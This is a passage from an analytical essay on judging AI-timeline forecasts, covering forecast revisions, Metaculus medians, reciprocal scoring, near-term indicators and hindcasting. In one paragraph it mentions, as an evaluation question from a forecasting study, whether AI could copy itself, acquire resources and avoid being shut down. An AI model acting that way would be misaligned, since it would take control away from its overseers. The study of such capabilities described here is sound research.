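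A large jump after a rare surprise can be coherent. The group's most aggressive model had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog had earlier noticed Kokotajlo's chance of AGI by the end of 2027 fall from 25% to 23%. If he would say 50% after seeing evidence that had a 4% chance of appearing, then 23% = 0.04 × 50% + 0.96 × 22%, so not seeing it should have lowered his forecast by only one point. His forecast moved from 25% to 23% and then to somewhere between 35% and 65%. The squared changes add up to at most 0.18, slightly less than the starting uncertainty of 0.19 (0.25 × 0.75). This test therefore gives no sign of a problem, but it could hardly reveal one from a single sequence of forecasts.

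A better check is to see what the forecaster's earlier model predicted, assuming the news was true. Lifland and colleagues took their August model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. In those futures, the median arrival date of the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. The revision therefore followed from their existing beliefs once they accepted METR's estimate. But they ran this calculation after the report, on a small subset of the simulations, and they say they don't yet know why the model was wrong.

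Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, argues that much of the revision is late. Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace, so in his view METR's findings should have surprised nobody, and many people were correcting an earlier failure to update. If he is right, the forecasters treated old information as news, which is drift. Settling the question would require forecasts of METR's findings that they had published before the report.

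Two further changes make the record harder to interpret. In August Lifland and colleagues announced that their forecasts would from then on assume the fastest technically feasible pace, after finding that some of the forecasters had already been assuming it and others may not have been. That change can raise a probability without any news about AI. In the same update, Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because forecasts based on time horizons, coding speed-ups and revenue gave nearly the same date. All three feed into one model with shared assumptions, so their agreement was weak support, and within three months the METR estimate differed unexpectedly from that model's prediction.

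The AI Futures Project's writers accept the principle behind the test. They told a reader that a year's data should reduce their uncertainty on average, though it could easily increase it.

### Metaculus's question on general AI

Barnett (2020) asked Metaculus users *When will the first general AI system be devised*, and the question has been open since 23 August 2020. The community's median was 2040 at the end of October 2022. Later copies of Metaculus pages show the median moving earlier, then later, then earlier again, much as the AI Futures Project's did.

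| Copy dated | Median | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
| Late October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 |
| After mid-May 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

The October 2025 figures come from the page of a related question by Anthony (2020), and the 2026 figures come from a Metaculus list of AGI questions. If the probability is spread evenly between the published dates, the chance of general AI by April 2030 was 50%, then about 33%, then about 44%. The movement, which is the sum of the squared changes, is 0.17² + 0.11² = 0.04. A rational forecaster who starts at 50% should expect a total movement of 0.25 by the time the answer is known, so the crowd has not changed its mind excessively.

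A crowd's median forecast can also shift when new members join, even if nobody changes their mind. When a Metaculus median for AGI fell suddenly in April 2022, a commenter in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) pointed out that about 60 people had joined the question within days, increasing the number of forecasters by about 20%. Scorers can avoid this problem by following the same people throughout.

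Metaculus has also tested directly whether forecasters can foresee their own revisions. Tamay (2020), in *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first*, asked users to predict the date that the site's top forecasters would give for AGI two years later. The community predicted May 2035, but the top forecasters' date turned out to be June 2030. News could explain a single five-year miss, since language models improved a great deal in those two years. A series of misses in the same direction would be strong evidence of drift.

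### Paying people to predict other forecasters

The belief-movement test measures coherence but gives forecasters no incentive to think harder about a distant question. Reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed, provides that incentive. The organiser splits skilled forecasters into groups that don't communicate and pays each person for how close they come to the other group's median forecast. The method assumes that if both groups are competent, the best way to guess the other's answer is to work out the right one. On questions with checkable answers, Karger and colleagues found that forecasts made under reciprocal scoring were about as accurate as those made under ordinary scoring.

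The main objection to reciprocal scoring, which scores forecasters on how well they predict another group's median, is that it rewards them for sharing that group's mistakes. Suppose someone has good reason to put AGI by 2040 at 40% but expects the other group's median to be 10%. If they are right about the median, a squared penalty takes 0.09 from their score for reporting 40% and nothing for reporting 10%. The method also rewards them for learning what most experts believe, which is easier than learning about AI. This matters a lot for AI forecasts because both groups in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress.

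That tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives median dates for advanced AI of 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts, and notes that nobody had evaluated superforecasters over such a period. The 14-year gap shows that two groups paid to predict each other's forecasts can misjudge each other's views, or understand them and still disagree. Neither date can be compared with a baseline yet.

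Organisers could learn more by using reciprocal scoring on AI questions that resolve within two or three years and comparing the groups' forecasts with a trend rule fixed in advance. If the forecasts beat the rule, the groups' long-run forecasts would deserve some extra weight. If the groups agreed with each other but did worse than the rule, their agreement would be weak evidence of accuracy.

### Near-term questions that should change long-run views

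Another approach is to find a question that resolves soon and whose answer should change what people believe about the distant one. The movement formula measures how useful such a question is. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a 20% chance, and gives AI a 40% chance of passing some test by 2028. If AI passes, they would raise their AGI forecast to 35%, and otherwise they would lower it to 10%. These numbers are coherent, because 0.4 × 35% + 0.6 × 10% = 20%. The expected movement is 0.4 × 0.15² + 0.6 × 0.10² = 0.015, and the starting uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the test would resolve about 9% of the uncertainty on average.

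The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, half of them worried that AI could cause a catastrophe and half sceptical, to look for questions that would be answered soon and narrow their disagreement. The best candidate was whether independent evaluators would find, before 2030, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to close only a small part of the gap, since much of their disagreement was about what would happen after 2030. The study was about the risk of catastrophe, but people who disagree about when a technology will arrive may have the same difficulty.

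The method depends on people honestly stating beforehand how they would react to an indicator's result and then reacting that way. Nobody can check a conditional forecast if its condition isn't met, and people who dislike a result can argue that the indicator was poor. In the 2022 tournament, short-range accuracy was not linked to long-run views, which suggests that indicators are of little use when chosen without first asking people how they would react.

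The AI Futures Project converts its near-term results into dates. Lifland and colleagues calculated in August that if progress continued at 75% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Kokotajlo put it in early 2028 at 60% of that pace. The conversion assumes that the pace stays constant and that the scenario put the milestones in the right order. A forecast that depends on an unproven scenario can look precise without being well supported.

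A useful result would require recording in advance the forecaster's probability for the indicator, a baseline's probability for it, and the forecaster's long-run probability both if the indicator occurs and if it doesn't. If the forecaster gave the indicator a 40% chance, a trend rule gave it 15%, and it occurred, the forecaster would score 1.4 bits better than the rule. That credit for the near-term forecast carries over to AGI only if the indicator really does make AGI more likely, and only the arrival of AGI can test that.

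### Replaying the past

Researchers can also use hindcasting, as Farmer and his colleagues did for costs, by giving a statistical rule or a language model only the information available in some earlier year and comparing its forecasts with what happened. This immediately yields results for ten- and twenty-year horizons. It assumes that the rule or model has no information from after the starting year and that the future will resemble the past.

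When a model is tested on past questions, information from after the forecast date leaks in easily. Paleka and colleagues warn that a search engine limited to old pages can still reveal what happened later, because people edit pages after their listed date and the ranking favours subjects that later became important. A language model may also have been trained on text written after its stated cut-off. Small leaks matter because forecasters' real advantages over baselines are small. A model with a Brier score of 0.20 without leakage, against a baseline of 0.21, has a skill score of 5%. If leaks give it the answers to a tenth of the questions, its Brier score falls to 0.18 and its apparent skill rises to 14%.

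Statistical rules only partly avoid this problem. The rule uses only old data, but the person who wrote it knows what happened later. Someone who designs a rule for AI progress today will probably give computing power a large role, which few people would have done in 1990. A language model trained only on text from before 1990 would be less affected by hindsight, but there is far less old text to train on, so a poor result might reflect a weak model rather than an unpredictable future.

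Replays test forecasting methods rather than people, but they can also provide a baseline for judging people's forecasts. AI researchers' forecasts from 2016 are a fixed record, with a Brier score of 0.21 on 32 tasks by February 2023. A rule or model restricted to information from 2016 could forecast the same tasks. If it scored clearly below 0.21 (lower is better), a better forecast was available at the time and the researchers missed it. If several reasonable versions all scored worse, that would be some evidence that the researchers' judgement added something, but not strong evidence, because there are only 32 tasks and they are related.
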